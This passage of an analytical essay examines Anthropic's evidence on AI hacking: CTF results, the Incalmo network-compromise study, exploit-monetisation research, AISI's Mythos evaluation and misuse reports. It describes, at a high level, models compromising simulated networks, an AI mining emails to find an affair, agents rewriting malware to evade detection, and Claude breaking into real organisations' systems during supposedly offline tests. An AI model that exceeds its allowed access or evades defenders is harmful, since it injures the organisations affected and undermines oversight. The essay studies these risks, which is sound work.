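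Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team, told Axios, "You need to start getting models to do the ..." Anthropic later wrote that it had begun doing this in the run-up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 by working on skills that help people secure code and networks.

### The two supporting studies

None of the puzzles involved taking over a company's network or making money from it, so Anthropic relies on other research for those parts of the argument.

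Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built a toolkit called Incalmo, which turns a model's general attack plan into exact computer commands. They tried six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Anthropic reports that with the toolkit, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more. Without it, no model completed an attack on any network, and the best result was Claude Sonnet 3.5 stealing a single file.

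One network imitated that of Equifax, the US credit bureau whose 2017 breach compromised the data of about 147 million customers, according to CIO Dive. All six models had at least partial success against this network. The research paper *Incalmo* (2025) describes one run by Claude Sonnet 4. Claude scanned the outward-facing network, made no progress at one web server, found login details stored as plain text, and used them to get into the databases.

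This is the evidence behind Anthropic's remark that Claude had replicated one of the costliest cyberattacks in history. However, the simulated networks had no active defences, and the attacks used only known flaws. The researchers had also designed some of the tools with these networks in mind, so Claude's success was partly due to the toolkit. Claude soon began to depend on it less. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, quotes Anthropic's later finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could beat a minority of the networks without the custom toolkit.

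The other study explains why cheap, mediocre attacks could matter. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, treat an attack as a business with a simple profit formula:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

When attacks cost a lot, attackers need many victims, so they target popular software and use the same crude method on everyone, such as encrypting files and demanding a ransom. A model that cuts the cost makes obscure programs worth attacking. It can also raise the profit per victim by searching each person's files for what they would pay most to keep private. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, it identified one who was having an affair.

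To test the idea about obscure programs, Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably the model that played in the spring contests, examine 200 Chrome browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It flagged 54 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. The model fees came to $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the labor of checking all 54 reports by hand. Claude could not yet produce working attacks. The researchers conclude that such attacks were probably not profitable in 2025 but would become so as prices fell.

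They also point out that models make mistakes, but if a tenth of a criminal's attacks fail, the criminal loses only about a tenth of the income. A defender's mistakes can do far more damage, as when Claude locked down its own network in the CCDC qualifier. This difference helps Anthropic's case more than the saying about one success does.

Neither study is independent of Anthropic. The company took part in the first, and Carlini, who co-wrote the second, worked there, though his co-authors came from Google DeepMind and two universities.

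### Where the argument is weak

In the contests, Claude attacked only puzzles that nobody was defending, and it defended only against professional attackers. Its better results in the puzzles may therefore reflect the lack of an opponent more than any natural advantage of attack. A fair comparison would also need Claude to attack a network that somebody was defending, and none of the seven contests included that.

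Puzzles are easier than real targets in other ways too. A CTF player knows that a flaw exists and that somebody designed a path to it. Include Security adds that a typical challenge is small, perhaps a 200-line encryption scheme, while a client's system can have millions of lines of code. A player who breaks the rules risks disqualification, whereas a professional tester who strays into the wrong system can do serious harm.

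Attackers need only one success to get into a network, but they usually have many more steps to take once inside, and somebody could notice them at any step. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a full takeover takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt.

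But nobody was defending that network either, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Suppose a defender had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step. An intruder who did every step perfectly would get through all 32 unnoticed only 19% of the time (0.95^32). With a 10% chance of detection, that falls to about 3%. Real steps are not equally risky, but once an attacker is inside, it is largely the attacker, rather than the defender, who has to succeed every time.

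The saying applies again when the attacker does not care who the victim is. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, a criminal who tries 100 companies can expect to succeed at about three. Cheap copies matter for this kind of crime, which is the kind Carlini and colleagues describe. Anthropic's argument therefore works better for opportunistic attacks on many targets than for an attack on one well-guarded network.

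Defence also includes finding and fixing flaws before anyone exploits them, which the CCDC tests only in part. At the same DEF CON where Lucas presented Claude's results, the US defence research agency DARPA announced the winners of a contest for automated systems that do this. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that the finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

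In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier thinks defenders currently have an advantage, because finding a flaw to fix it is easier for an AI than finding it and building an attack. He expects the advantage to shrink as stronger models reach the public. It also depends on somebody applying the fix. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they had found to the developers of the browser extensions, only one developer replied and fixed the problem.

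### What later evidence adds

The claim that AI automates simple attacks now looks too modest. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level CTF tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025, the month Claude scored zero at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier.

Less skilled people have also gained. The chatbots of 2025 gave people no statistically significant advantage on RAND's hacking challenges. In 2026, Claude Code solved all of the challenges for less than $20, using prompts that contained no real security knowledge. RAND cautions that CTFs don't measure what AI does for defenders, and Anthropic's puzzle results have the same limitation.

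In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) compares such users with earlier amateurs who relied on attack tools that others had written. He adds that skilled attackers still get better results from AI systems.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes how real attackers used Claude, based on 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered.

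The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Use also shifted from getting into networks towards working inside them, the stage where detection matters most. These figures cover only people whom Anthropic caught and could study in detail, and Anthropic assigned the risk scores itself, so the figures are better evidence of how misuse is changing than of how common it is.

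Detection may not remain as strong a defence as the arithmetic above suggests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products had recognised its malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it. Anthropic says that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders can write them.

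In another case, a criminal collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. Still, they suggest that attackers can get a model to do useful work for long stretches if they build the right software around it.

Anthropic found that Claude broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents in 2026, during contest-style tests on machines that Anthropic's staff wrongly believed had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and that neither of the two victims the company had managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

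### A thin response to the post

Little published criticism addressed the post itself. Most coverage repeated the Axios preview, sometimes less carefully. ObserveNow's *Anthropic’s Claude Outperforms Humans in Cybersecurity Red Team Challenges*, which cites the Axios newsletter, calls PicoCTF, a school contest, "elite". PentesterLab's *AI, FileJacking and analysing CVE-2025-54366!* (2025), a reading list for security testers, linked to the post the day after it appeared but offered no opinion. Goldman's short report on the DEF CON talk included no outside comment.

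The fullest response from a practitioner is *Claude vs Humans*, by the pseudonymous ToxSec, written for bug bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting flaws to companies. ToxSec expects AI to find the easy flaws, so that companies will pay only for the rare ones that need human ingenuity: "The ceiling still belongs to the best humans. But the floor just rose". ToxSec accepts Anthropic's results and explains what they mean for this one trade, but does not examine the argument about attack and defence.

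Better-known researchers shared the worry. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) warned that AI agents could tip the balance completely towards attackers. Their list of the summer's milestones included the DARPA contest and a criminal's use of Claude to automate an extortion campaign, but not Claude's competition results. Much like Anthropic, they reasoned that an agent can help an attacker through speed or scale even if it is no better than a person. They also described how AI could strengthen defence, and called all of these forecasts speculation.

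Other commentators were more interested in why Anthropic publishes such work. Jen Weedon, who lectures at Columbia University, told Goldman that the Frontier Red Team's place in the policy division "shows how security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Wendy Anderson, a former US Defense Department staffer, said that companies known for safety help shape the rules and gain access to the most valuable government work.

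Graham defended the work by saying that the public needs to know about these risks, and that he knew of no other team whose explicit job was to find them quickly and tell people. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who runs the policy division, said the main purpose was to learn about safety, though he also expected the work to lead to a far larger market for AI. Herb Lin of Stanford University said a harder test would be whether Anthropic put its business second when its own policy team raised a legitimate national security concern.

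The contest post fits both views of the company. It reports two scores of zero and prints a log of Claude rambling about philosophy, which an advertisement would leave out, but its "top 25%" summary is more flattering than the full list of placings. Outsiders can compare at least the Hack The Box result with the organisers' data, which is an advantage over some of Anthropic's other evidence. Clark told Goldman that the company's unpublished tests were impossible to game because nobody outside had seen them, but this also means that outsiders cannot check them.

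The same suspicion returned, more sharply, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. He noted that Aisle, a security company, had found the same flaws with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. Yet he wrote that the people panicking were right about the problem, though not necessarily about its timing. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) argue that society should not leave decisions about such models to the companies that make them.

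### What CTF players made of it

By 2026, CTF players had a more immediate complaint, about AI in their contests generally rather than Anthropic's entries. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) is an essay by a player whose team regularly finished in the top ten of leading international contests until the end of 2025. It argues that open online contests have become "pay-to-win". A team can let agents solve the easy and medium challenges for the first hour and then put its people on whatever is left, so a high ranking increasingly reflects automation and spending on AI models. Organisers can forbid this, but they can hardly enforce the ban when people play at home.

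The author worries most about beginners. CTFs used to let new players watch themselves improve. Now beginners have to compete with agents, which pushes them to use AI before they have learned the skills it replaces. The author notes that chess engines are also far stronger than human players, but players may not consult them during a match.

If this is right, contests no longer offer the human baselines that Anthropic wanted from them. A team's placing in 2026 may mostly reflect how well its agents performed against other teams' agents. According to the essay, PlaidCTF no longer runs.

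Some players disagree. Members of Organizers, a semi-retired top team, told Include Security that the best contests still have hard, enjoyable challenges that resist AI. The essay accepts this but argues that few people reach the finals of these contests, and that the qualifiers are easier to automate. Kuznicki's 2026 DEF CON poster, *The Collapse of the Skill Barrier*, describes building an automated solver as the most fun of a series of AI projects.

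Shapira, an active player, finds the change fascinating but regrets that a fast agent can take away some of a puzzle's mystery. He also warns against expecting one number for how good AI is at CTFs, because results depend on the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and whether the challenges are new. In CTFusion, a research project he cites, the success rate was 14.4% on a static set of challenges and 6.3% on fresh ones in live contests. This gap supports Anthropic's decision to test Claude on puzzles nobody had seen before.
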